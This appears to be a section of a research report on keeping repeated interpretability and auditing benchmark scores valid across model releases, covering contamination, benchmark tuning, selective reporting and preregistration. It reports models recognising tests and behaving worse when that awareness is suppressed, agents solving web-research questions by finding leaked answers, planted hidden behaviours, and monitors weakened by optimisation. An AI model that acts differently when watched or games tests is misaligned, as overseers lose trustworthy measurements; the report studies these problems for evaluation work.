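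Sheshadri and colleagues released their training data and the pipeline that produces AuditBench's models, so a developer could reuse the data with each new checkpoint. The data describe a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and the system prompt tells the model to play it. The developer would first have to check that the new checkpoint adopts this role as readily as the last one did.

Planting a behaviour in a small model takes little compute. Finetuning a 1-billion-parameter model in *The Model Organism Lottery* took about 30 minutes on one A100, an older data-centre GPU. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, planting a behaviour in an 8-billion-parameter model took about 125 minutes on one H100. At that rate, 14 behaviours, three planting methods and three seeds would need about 260 GPU-hours. If compute grows in proportion to model size,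 a model 100 times larger would need about 26,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $80,000 at a hypothetical price of $3 per hour. These estimates exclude failed attempts to reach the target strength and the audits themselves.

Integrated training takes far more compute, because the developer has to repeat a stage of post-training for every behaviour. Each run took about four hours on four H100s, even for the 1-billion-parameter models. A developer could use integrated training for only one or two behaviours and distillation for the other hard cases.

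## How could contamination distort repeated scores?

Contamination happens when benchmark content reaches a model, tool, investigator or judge before or during a test. In an ordinary benchmark, the main risk is that the model has memorised the answers, which raises its score. In most interpretability benchmarks, the scored answer doesn't come from the model. A circuit, for example, is a set of connections that a model could not output even if its training data included all of MIB. But contamination can still change the model's activations, improve the tool or give the investigator the answer, and some of these effects lower the score.

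For tracking, the important question is whether contamination changes between reports. Suppose that it affects a share $\alpha$ of a benchmark's items and changes the score on those items by $\delta$ on average. The difference between two reports is then

$$\Delta s = \Delta s_{\text{clean}} + \delta(\alpha_2 - \alpha_1)$$

With a hypothetical $\delta$ of 0.1, a rise in $\alpha$ from 10% to 40% adds 0.03 to the score. That is almost four times the minimum reliable difference that Chanin found for sae-probes. If $\alpha$ were 40% in both reports, both scores would be too high, but the difference between them would be right. Public benchmarks usually spread across the web over time, so the training data of later checkpoints will tend to contain more of them.

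### Benchmark prompts in the checkpoint's training data

MIB's school science questions come from ARC, which has been public since 2018, so recent models have probably seen many of them. A model that has memorised a question may recall the answer from a few distinctive words instead of comparing the four options. If it would have answered correctly without memorising the question, its accuracy stays the same but the circuit it uses changes.

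Contamination could make the score better or worse. If recall uses only a few components, a small circuit will match the model well and CMD will improve. If the model both recalls the answer and works it out, the task involves more components and CMD may get worse. The size of this effect on MIB is unknown. A developer could test for it by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the circuits for old and new questions in one checkpoint.

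In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They paired each bug with a similar one from the same project that was not in the benchmark, then asked models which files the fix would change. GPT-4.1 named a correct file within three guesses for 71% of the benchmark bugs and 61% of the others. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 points, so the ten-point gap could have been due to chance. A comparison of circuits would probably need several hundred new questions.

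New IOI sentences are very easy to produce, because a program can put new names and objects into the templates. New ARC questions need a human author or a careful check, although ARC otherwise suits newer models best.

In SAEBench, memorised text could lower the reconstruction score. A model predicts memorised passages very confidently, and an SAE's small errors may disrupt this recall more than they disrupt ordinary predictions. The SAE would then seem to fit the new checkpoint less well.

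### Investigators that already know the planted behaviours

AuditBench's 14 behaviours are public, and its agent may make ten guesses about each target. An investigator that had learned the list could guess the same ten behaviours every time and succeed on 71% of the targets ($10/14$) without examining any of them. The original agent scored lower, even with its best tool.

Partial knowledge would also raise the success rate, because an investigator that vaguely remembers a model that praised Anthropic employees will think of testing for that trigger. The higher rate can hide the value of white-box tools. If the investigator already succeeds in 80% of runs using chat alone, no tool can add more than 20 percentage points.

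Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in the 2025 game by choosing an investigator that had no knowledge of the original paper. A developer measuring each new release as an investigator doesn't have that choice.

Contamination can also affect the target model. A future checkpoint may have been trained on text about PRISM-4, AuditBench's fictional assistant, before anyone plants a behaviour. The name alone might then prompt the model to mention hidden behaviours, which would make the audit easier. Or the model might recognise the set-up and behave normally, which would make the audit harder.

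### Benchmark text in the tool's training data

In the clearest case, Anthropic's July 2025 agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the fictional documents and failed with one trained without them. A developer who knowingly left those documents in a general training corpus could report a large improvement even though the target had not changed.

SAEBench has a milder version of the problem. Its language tasks use text from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and its recipe trains SAEs on the Pile, which includes Europarl. SAE training doesn't use the task labels, so any increase in the score is probably small. The increase should also be similar for every checkpoint as long as the recipe uses the same text in the same order. Replacing the Pile with a newer corpus could change the score.

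Probes learn from labels, so overlap between training and test data matters more for them. If the same text appears in both sets, a probe can memorize it, which raises AxBench or sae-probes scores. Removing duplicates once, before freezing the data, solves this.

### Answers that an agent finds during the test

An agent with web access can look up a public benchmark while taking it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes 11 questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran the questions, the agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five stayed correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

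The corrected score depends on the method of correction. For the single-agent score of Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted three flagged answers as wrong without running them again. The same rule would have lowered the multi-agent score by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24. A series of reports therefore needs to use the same rule each time.

These effects are small because each leak revealed only one answer. In an auditing game, a single page listing AuditBench's behaviours would help with all 56 targets.

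Web pages about benchmark tasks are often easy to find. Yang and colleagues ran 40 searches about 20 SWE-bench tasks, and 35 of them returned a page about the task in the top ten results. Seven searches led directly to the solution and 23 led to part of it. This doesn't show that any agent used those pages.

They also examined nine agent benchmark set-ups for three contamination routes: training data, lookup during the test, and leaks in the test software. They could not rule out any route in any set-up. They confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all through the test software. An auditing game could have the same fault if the investigator could see a file name such as "flattery-kto".

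Blocking web access and checking the logs would remove most of this risk. Checking logs alone is less reliable, and the UK AI Security Institute treats the number of cheating attempts its monitor detects as a lower bound. The standard versions of SAEBench, AxBench and MIB don't use an agent that searches the web, so this risk mainly affects auditing games.

### Judges and investigators related to the target

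A judge from the target's own model family may share its tendencies. In the May 2026 version of the 2025 game, for example, one Claude model investigated another. A related investigator may more easily predict what the target would do, which raises the success rate. It may also treat a shared fault, such as mild flattery, as normal and not report it, which lowers the rate.

Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 grade its successor, Opus 4.8, on one alignment test, and checked whether the grader favoured work labelled as Claude's. This check can reveal favouritism, but not mistakes that both models make. Having an unrelated model grade a sample of the same transcripts would help find them.

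AuditBench largely avoids the problem by using a Claude investigator on Llama targets. AxBench has a different overlap, because GPT-4o mini both writes the steering prompts and grades the answers. If it gives answers higher grades because they came from its own prompts, the prompting score is too high and steering looks worse in comparison.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can recognise that it is being tested without having seen the benchmark, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Like contamination, this threatens validity, because the score may describe how the model works during tests rather than in normal use.

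Recent models can often recognise a test. When AISI asked Claude Opus 4.8 to tell tests from real use, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Without being asked, Opus 4.8 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.3% of runs on one sabotage test and 1.2% on another. Counting such remarks can miss cases. The 2026 overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes behaviour in Anthropic's Mythos that suggested awareness, although no sign of this appeared in its written reasoning.

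The difference between test prompts and ordinary ones is also visible in activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to separate the two in six open models, and the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at each model's best layer. Earlier work described in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering can also change this internal signal.

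A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model's guess about a test's purpose may therefore affect its behaviour more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

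Some interpretability scores are fairly well protected from contamination. Suppose recognising a test adds the same vector $e$ to every activation. Difference-in-means subtracts one average from another, so $e$ cancels and the direction $w$ stays the same. Every text's score shifts by the same amount, $w \cdot e$, so the AUROC doesn't change. MIB's circuits are protected for a similar reason, because patching doesn't change anything that is the same in the original and counterfactual prompts.

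Probe scores are more vulnerable to distortion when one class looks more like a test than the other. For example, "How can I kill a person?" looks more like a safety test than a question about killing a Python process. A probe trained on such pairs may partly detect whether a prompt looks like a test. Its score could then rise on a checkpoint that more readily represents prompts as tests, even if that checkpoint represents harm no more clearly. SAE scores could also shift, because latents that respond to tests would become active and raise L0.

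Auditing games are probably the most exposed to contamination. A target model that detects signs of an audit may suppress its planted behaviour, and a question such as "Do you flatter users?" reveals what the auditor is looking for. Developers could check for this by measuring how often the target shows the behaviour in realistic conversations and in response to audit prompts. If the rate is 70% in realistic conversations but 30% on audit prompts, a failed audit is weak evidence against the interpretability tools.

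### Can anyone detect contamination?

Researchers have built statistical tests for whether a model trained on a given set of texts. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 models:

- LLM Dataset Inference checks whether the model finds the benchmark more predictable than similar texts that it has never seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same, but has a small language model write the comparison texts.
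- CoDeC shows the model another item from the benchmark before each item. An example usually helps with unfamiliar material, so the method counts how often it makes the model less confident.

Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. LLM Dataset Inference did best on the Pythia models, with 28 of 32 correct, but it failed on OLMo 2. That model had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a maths benchmark, but not on those of the MMLU and DROP benchmarks. The method flagged all three at every model size, probably because it responded to ordinary differences between training and test questions rather than to exposure.

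Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 12 of 32 cases on Pythia with 2,000 documents per set, and in 23 when its text generator had nearly all the available data. CoDeC flagged every set of Pythia texts as training data, including sets the models had never seen. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot be used to certify that a benchmark is uncontaminated, and that records of the training data are better evidence.

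A result of "no contamination found" can also mean that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of seen items that a test would detect 80% of the time:

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e_f\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items and $e_f$ is the gap, in standard deviations, between the detector's scores on seen and unseen items. MIB's multiple-choice task has 50 test prompts. If $e_f = 1$, the test is reliable only when the model has seen about 35% of them. For one of SAEBench's probing tasks, which has 5,000 texts, the threshold is 3.5%.

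Even these figures are optimistic. In all nine settings that passed the validity checks, tests designed with the formula to have 80% power had between 1% and 74%. A stricter method, which computes a guaranteed lower bound on $\alpha$, never produced a bound above zero with 512 items. Certifying that a model had seen 10% to 20% of a benchmark would take roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items.

The type of exposure also matters. Shihab and colleagues trained a small Pythia model on 200 reading questions, repeating each four times, and compared it with the same model trained without them. The gap was 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies of the questions, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with scrambled words. When the model had seen only the answers, the gap was −0.01, which is indistinguishable from no exposure.

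This is a problem for auditing games because an article about AuditBench can reveal the planted behaviours without containing any test prompts. A more direct check is to ask the investigator to list AuditBench's planted behaviours. A correct list proves contamination, but an incorrect one is only weak evidence against it.

Developers have an advantage over outsiders because they can search their own training data. The limits that Shihab and colleagues derive don't apply to such a search. The search finds exact copies easily, but it can still miss paraphrases and summaries.

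### How well the defences work

Hidden test sets are the most familiar defence, and MIB already has them. They work only until someone leaks the items, which can't be undone. White-box tests also require the developer to share the model or the organisers to share the prompts. An independent organisation with access to the weights could run the test without revealing its contents to the developer.

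A gap between scores on a benchmark's public and hidden sets can be a sign of contamination. For MIB's most suitable method, EAP-IG on inputs, CMD differed by at most 0.01 between the two sets. If a later checkpoint scored 0.05 better on the public set than on the hidden set, contamination would be a likely explanation.

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark authors put in every file. Developers can remove any document that contains it from their training data, and researchers can test whether a model can complete it. This takes almost no effort, but it depends on developers applying the filter and on people keeping the code when they copy the text. A blog post that lists AuditBench's behaviours would normally not include the code. A model's failure to complete the code is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't seen the benchmark.

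New items protect against memorised prompts. A program can generate new IOI sentences or new decision rules for Pando, along with the correct answers. Natural text is harder to replace, because new concept lists or new synthetic data can change the scores of an unchanged model, as they did for AxBench and the submarine behaviour.

Auditing games could use new secret behaviours for each report. The organisers would publish each set after using it, so that others could check the results. Changing the behaviours protects against investigators that have read the old answers, although an investigator could still learn what kinds of behaviour researchers tend to plant.

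### Fixed items or fresh ones?

A fixed benchmark becomes more contaminated with time, whereas a fresh one makes scores harder to compare. The cost of replacing items can be large. Suppose that the success rate in an auditing game varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 points. Replacing all 14 behaviours gives the difference between two reports a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{30}{\sqrt{14}} = 11.3 \text{ points}$$

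even if nothing else changes. A difference would have to exceed about 22 points to be reliable, compared with 4.4 points for AuditBench's fixed targets. Replacing only four of the 14 behaviours would reduce the threshold to about 12 points.

A better solution is to run each new secret set on both the old and the new checkpoint. The items are new to both checkpoints, and because both are tested on the same items, differences in difficulty between sets largely cancel out. The developer has to keep the old checkpoint working and pay for two runs. If the behaviours have to be planted in the checkpoints, the training cost also doubles, from roughly $80,000 to $160,000 in the earlier example.

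The old public items are still worth running beside the secret ones. Suppose a new investigator succeeds on 60% of the public targets, up from its predecessor's 40%, but on only 45% of the secret targets, also up from 40%. Prior knowledge of the public targets is then a likely reason for most of the 20-point gain.

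## How could tuning to the benchmark distort repeated scores?

Benchmark-specific tuning means making choices that raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Tool builders can adjust their methods to the test, developers can train or select checkpoints that score well, and people reporting results can choose the layer, SAE width, seed or metric that looks best. One company may do all three. Unlike contamination, this tuning doesn't require anyone to have seen the answers.

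### Reporting the best of several runs

The effect of selective reporting is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that a reporter runs a test $n$ times on one checkpoint and publishes only the highest score. If the runs differ only by normally distributed noise, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the published score will on average be

$$\mu + e_n\sigma$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten runs, $e_n$ is about 1.54. In Chanin's audit of SAEBench, TPP with the top 50 latents had a mean of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021. Picking the best of ten equally good runs would therefore add about 0.032, or a third of the score.

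| Runs | $e_n$ | Added to TPP, top 50 | Added to sae-probes, $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.053 | 0.005 |

If every report gives the best score from ten runs, the inflation cancels on average when reports are compared. But if the number of runs grows from one report to the next, so does the inflation. A developer that ran the test once for its first release, then three, ten and 100 times for the next three, could expect to publish TPP scores of about 0.094, 0.112, 0.126 and 0.147 for an unchanged model. No step reaches the minimum reliable difference of 0.083, but many readers would see a trend. On sae-probes, which has far less reseed noise, the same practice would add only 0.6% to the score.

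A fixed rule can have this effect too. If a report always gives the score at the best layer, and a new checkpoint has 60 layers where the old one had 30, the extra layers add about 0.28 standard deviations to the score by chance alone, assuming the noise at each layer is independent.

Choosing between metrics gives a reporter even more freedom. On nine of the scores for Chanin's four similar SAE variants, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds. The metrics' rankings of these SAEs were also almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, and the rankings from sparse probing with $k = 1$ even tended to disagree with those at $k = 10$. A reporter who sees all the results before choosing a metric can probably find one that favours the new checkpoint.

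Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models' estimates are pulled towards a number they have just seen, as people's often are. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher free to choose among these combinations could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as evidence of a robust result.

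### Adjusting a tool to the test

Most interpretability tools have settings that researchers must choose by trial and error. To choose them for AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models. These covered six of the 14 behaviours, with one model trained on transcripts and one on synthetic documents for each behaviour, and all had the weaker SFT training against confession. They tried nine steering strengths and 11 thresholds for filtering out incoherent SAE output, using quick static tests instead of full agent runs. They also dropped steering vectors for personas such as a pirate, which did worse on these models.

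This split limits overfitting only if the final score leaves out the development models, but AuditBench's overall results include them. They make up 12 of the 28 SFT-trained models, including the one whose opposition to AI regulation the agent found more often with SAEs.

Tuning probably had little effect on the overall results, because the researchers tuned only a few settings. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on SFT models trained with synthetic documents. They made little difference on SFT models trained with transcripts, even though that group included just as many development models. If tuning explained the gain, both groups should have shown it. A stricter score would still exclude every model with one of the six development behaviours, leaving 32 models.

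The whole suite is now public, so later tool builders don't have to respect the split. They can tune on all 56 models, or read the published success rates for each model and design a tool for the hard ones. Even a team that does neither may try five methods and publish the one that works best on AuditBench.

The split also cannot protect against features that all the models share. The most successful black-box tool, which has the target continue ordinary text, found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained with synthetic documents. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this format matches those models' training. A builder could keep getting better at recovering planted documents without getting better at finding natural faults, which don't come from such documents. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and colleagues (2026) likewise find that how a behaviour is planted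 affects which interpretability methods appear to work.

A tool builder could raise SAEBench's automated interpretation score while making the descriptions less specific. The test rewards descriptions that separate texts that activate a latent from mostly random ones, so "sports" may score well for a latent that responds only to tennis. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls it a collision when one description fits several features, and reports a collision rate of 82.1% among descriptions written by experts. It predicts that automated systems optimised for detection scores will do at least as badly, but does not test this.

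Tuning can make a later checkpoint look worse as well as better. If researchers choose an SAE's learning rate on the old checkpoint and reuse it on the new one, the new one may score lower because the rate wasn't tuned for it. A frozen recipe can avoid this by using the same search for every checkpoint rather than the same settings. For example, researchers could try the same nine steering strengths on the same development data for each checkpoint, then score the best strength on separate data.

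### Training a model for its interpretability score

Developers can also change the model itself. Steerling-8B, the model built around human-readable concepts, is the clearest example, because its training objective overlaps with the metrics its developers report. Just before predicting a token, the model rewrites its activation as a sum:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ comes from concepts with human-readable names, $\hat{u}$ comes from concepts the model learned without names, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Training rewards the model for predicting text, detecting the right named concepts, using $\hat{u}$ to account for what those concepts miss, and keeping $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ from carrying the same information.

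The table compares these goals with the four metrics in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The forecasts come from trends in smaller models.

| Metric | Counterpart in training | Forecast | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Same formula | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Same formula | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Related goal | 0.915 | 0.876 |
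| Known concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | None directly | 3.870 | 3.770 |

Training directly optimised two of the four metrics, and those two matched or beat their forecasts, while the other two fell slightly short. This is what one would expect if training improved the optimised scores somewhat more than interpretability in general, but four results are too few to establish a pattern, and the forecasts are rough.

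The developers computed the first three metrics on text held out from training. This shows that the model did not just memorise the training labels, but not that the formulas measure what people want. Concept contribution, for example, is the share of a prediction's score that comes from concepts rather than the remainder, whether or not those concepts are named. If named concepts supply 70% of a prediction, unnamed ones 20% and the remainder 10%, the metric is 0.9. It stays at 0.9 if a later checkpoint reverses the first two figures, although people can then interpret much less of the prediction. Reporting the named share separately would reveal the change.

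Known concept alignment is the most independent of the four because no part of the training objective directly rewards it. An LLM judge rates how well the tokens that a concept promotes match the concept's name. The rise in this score with scale in the smaller models is better evidence of real progress than a fall in the concept loss. However, the names come from the same labelling system that supplied the training data, so a mistake in that system could affect both.

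### Telling real progress from a satisfied metric

Training for interpretability is real progress if it helps people do things the training did not directly reward, such as predicting the model's behaviour on new tasks or finding a planted fault. If the trained score improves but these things get no easier, the training has only satisfied the metric.

This is known to happen through concept leakage, where a concept's activation carries information that its name does not suggest. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps predict that a person is male. The model's predictions may be excellent, and the concept may still track youth fairly well, but anyone who reads it as "young" will misunderstand the prediction. Steerling's developers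 name leakage as a risk and counter it by sometimes substituting the true concept labels during training.

The same paper describes a test for leakage. Researchers choose the concepts least relevant to a task, then train one classifier to do the task from the concepts' true labels and another to do it from the model's activations for those concepts. For example, if the task were recognising medical texts, the concepts might be weather and cookery. If the first classifier's accuracy were 0.50 and the second's were 0.80, the 0.30 gap would suggest that the activations for weather and cookery also carry medical information. A developer could repeat this test on every checkpoint without retraining the model.

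A more demanding test is to retrain the model on shuffled labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) did this with image classifiers that first predict named concepts and then use them to choose a category. Shuffling gives each image another image's concepts, so a classifier that relies only on those concepts should drop to chance. Two designs fell to or near chance, but a third stayed almost as accurate as before, so its concept layer was passing on other information. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model this way would be expensive, but a developer could test the training recipe on a smaller model.

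Some leakage may be worth accepting. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that predictions can become substantially worse when a model is restricted to its named concepts. Steerling carries the rest of the information in unnamed concepts and a remainder, both openly labelled, which is less misleading than hiding it in a named concept. A repeated report should measure whether the leakage grows from one release to the next.

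The independent measure must not share components with the measure used in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward based on surface features of its answers, and designed a separate score to reveal when the model was exploiting them. Before training, that score ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. After training, almost all the answers were wrong and nearly every one scored close to 0.99, so the score no longer distinguished between them. Optimising a model against an internal monitor can likewise make that monitor less informative.

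For Steerling, a suitable measure might be an audit in which investigators use the model's named concepts to look for planted behaviours that played no part in the model's design. Direct probes on a different list of concepts would take less work, but they would show only that the model contains the information, not that its named concepts describe that information correctly.

### Choosing which checkpoint to release

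A developer can raise a benchmark score without training for it by saving many checkpoints and releasing the one that scores highest. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes this process for a model that suggests code edits. A developer could use an interpretability benchmark in the same way, though the test in Microsoft's paper does not measure interpretability.

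The team wrote 19 test cases based on important failures and ran them on checkpoints 100 training steps apart. When a checkpoint did well, they also tested others close to it, sometimes every ten steps. Scores in the two runs that produced the released models ranged from 14 to 19, and each released checkpoint had the highest score in its run.

Chance can produce much of such a lead. If every checkpoint had the same 85% probability of passing each case, the average score would be 16.2, but the best of ten checkpoints would average 18.3. The real differences were probably not all noise, since each run had consecutive checkpoints that scored 18 or more. Even so, Microsoft states that the scores are "not independent evidence of overall quality". Among nine candidates for the second model, the scores were almost unrelated to how much suggested code users kept.

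Picking checkpoints this way is reasonable as a first filter, and the team followed it with larger tests, internal use and experiments with real users. The problem would be publishing the filter's score as a measure of the released model. The user experiments have the same problem, because the team used their results both to choose a model and to report its benefits. Microsoft acknowledges that this can exaggerate the benefits.

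A developer that selected releases by their RAVEL or AuditBench scores would need to test the chosen checkpoint again. Using new random seeds would remove the part of the checkpoint's lead over the others that came from a lucky run, and using new test items would also remove the part that came from happening to suit the old items.

### Some tuning is useful

One could object that people should tune to a benchmark because it exists to drive improvement, and AuditBench supports this view. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of white-box tools too long and noisy for the agent, and their SAE and activation oracle tools needed several rounds of filtering. Without any tuning, the benchmark would have measured how badly people had set up the tools.

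Developers already optimise models for imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that only research can show whether using a model's internals in training is any worse. Some commenters reply that interpretability is most valuable as a check that developers never use in training.

Tuning a tool to the benchmark is useful to the extent that the gain carries over to behaviours its builders have not seen. A secret test set can show whether it does, just as it can reveal contamination. But even a real improvement in a tool can distort a series of scores meant to track changes in models, as the new SAE pipeline for AxBench could have done. A developer can keep one series with the frozen recipe and another with the best current tool. For the second series, the developer should also run each new tool on the previous checkpoint,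 so that readers can separate the tool's effect from the model's.

### Preregistered settings

Preregistration means publishing the settings and the rules for interpreting a result before running the test. Psychology adopted it after a large replication project found significant results in only 36% of replications, compared with 97% of the original studies. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results, which suggests that preregistration reduces selective reporting.

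Her template for experiments with AI agents would suit auditing games with few changes. Researchers must state the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the judge, and a rule for refused or malformed answers. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. For SAEBench, a developer would add the layer, the SAE widths and sparsity levels, the seeds, and the main metric.

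*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) set its criteria for a positive result before testing a trained scorer of explanations. One criterion was that the scorer keep at least half its score when the explanation was blank. It kept 12%, and the researchers recorded the outcome as "not shown" without changing the criterion.

A written plan can still differ from what people run. In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026), the registered document still mentioned a 60-step training run from an earlier version, while the code used 300 steps. Registering the code and its configuration file along with the description would prevent this. The study also set a stability rule in advance that the standard deviation across seeds must stay below 25% of the mean in most of its development models. TPP with the top 50 latents would just meet that limit on the SAE in the table, at 23%,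 so a tracking benchmark needs a stricter one.

Preregistration is weak if a developer can run the test privately, see the results and then register the settings that worked. Repeated benchmarks can avoid this because the developer can register the settings for the next report before training the next checkpoint, when there is no model to tune them to. For an unfamiliar architecture, the registered plan needs general rules, such as using the layer halfway through the model, and the report should explain any departure from them.

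### Reporting every configuration

Publishing all the runs lets readers calculate the average instead of relying on the best one. The average of ten TPP runs would have a standard error of about 0.007 and no upward bias. Running the whole suite ten times on a consumer GPU, at 115 minutes per run, would take about 19 hours per SAE, not counting preparation.

Readers cannot check whether "every configuration" really includes every run, so they don't know how many variants a developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) therefore calculates how many hidden attempts there could have been without invalidating a claim.

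The formula for the best of $n$ runs gives a simple version of this check. Suppose a report claims a gain of 0.04 on TPP with the top 50 latents over a well-measured old average. The best of about 22 runs on an unchanged model would be expected to show the same gain by chance. A gain of 0.01 on sae-probes with $k = 5$ is five standard deviations, so it would take more than a million runs. These run counts cover only reseed noise. A reporter who also varied the SAE's training seed or the layer could produce the same gain with far fewer attempts.

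### Held-out metrics and outside operators

New test items show whether a tool or model has adapted to the old items, and a held-out metric can show whether it has adapted to the scoring formula. For example, if a developer uses sae-probes to choose its SAE recipe, RAVEL disentanglement could be the held-out metric because it tests whether editing latents changes the model's answers as intended. An automated interpretation score would be a weaker choice because, like sae-probes, it tests only whether people can read the latents.

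A held-out metric has to be steady enough to interpret. SAEBench's metrics agree poorly on similar SAEs, so a rise in one and a fall in another may be noise. The metric also stops being held out once developers use it to choose models, so a series would need to replace it occasionally and run both the old and new metrics for at least one report.

An outside operator can keep items and metrics secret and run the test with the registered settings. But developers can still distort the scores if they decide which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where some companies could test many model variants privately and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points. Meta tested 27 variants before one Llama 4 release.

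An operator could prevent this by accepting one checkpoint per release and publishing its score whatever the result. Developers who want to test earlier candidates could use the public items, or use the private items and have the operator publish the number of attempts beside the final score.

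## What do developers already repeat, and what would a frozen report need?

Developers of large commercial models usually publish a system card with each release, describing how they tested the model. Some of these tests use the model's internals, so a frozen interpretability report would have existing work to build on. But Anthropic reports no score from SAEBench, AxBench, MIB or AuditBench in the white-box sections of its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. It uses the kinds of tools these benchmarks test to investigate particular behaviours, including evaluation awareness, which it has examined in several cards.

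### How Anthropic measures evaluation awareness

Anthropic measures how much evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour by weakening the model's internal signal that it is being tested and checking whether the model then behaves worse.

To find the signal, researchers run the model on pairs of prompts and subtract one prompt's activations from the other's. In one pair, the first prompt describes an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second describes an AI talking with a user. The researchers then subtract the resulting vector from the model's activations at every layer while the model takes the usual safety tests.

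For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used four such vectors and several control vectors from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The controls were used to show how much any disturbance of that size changes behaviour. Anthropic used a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer. This was roughly the most it could apply without making the output garbled or strange.

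Only the vector from the testing and conversation pair had a clear effect. In automated audits, where another model acts out scenarios with the target and grades its behaviour, Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Most of the increase came from cooperating with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in separate tests of blackmail, sabotage, deception and flattery. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than it appears in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect real users too.

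Anthropic had used the same general method on Opus 4.5. It later repeated the method on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, using three vectors instead of four. On Opus 4.7, the effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than on earlier models, but still modest.

This is close to a time series, but the numbers are hard to compare. Researchers compute new vectors for each model, and a more accurate vector removes more of the signal, so the effect can grow even if the new model depends on the signal no more than the old one did. The audits change too. Anthropic ran the steered audits of Opus 4.6 on a slightly older version of its audit software than it used for the main audits, and warns that the numbers may not match exactly even within the Opus 4.6 card. The fairest figure to track would be the increase in misbehaviour that the vector causes in each model, minus the increase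 that the control vectors cause.

### Awareness that the model does not mention

Anthropic also estimated how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. Researchers took transcripts of a contrived blackmail scenario and had an activation oracle describe the activations at 50 random tokens. They counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested it was thinking about being in a test. The rate was very high. Steering lowered it substantially, but it remained fairly high even when the model had almost stopped mentioning tests.

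This rate depends heavily on the number of tokens. If the oracle wrongly mentions a test on a share $q$ of tokens, and these errors are independent, the share of transcripts that count as aware by mistake is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens sampled. With a hypothetical $q$ of 2%, this is 64% for 50 tokens and 87% for 100. A later card that sampled twice as many tokens could report a large increase for an unchanged model. Running the oracle on ordinary conversations would show how common such false alarms are.

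Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 and found further cases of unspoken awareness. They confirmed their case studies with independent methods. But every release needs a newly trained autoencoder, so a difference in results between two releases could come from the autoencoder's training.

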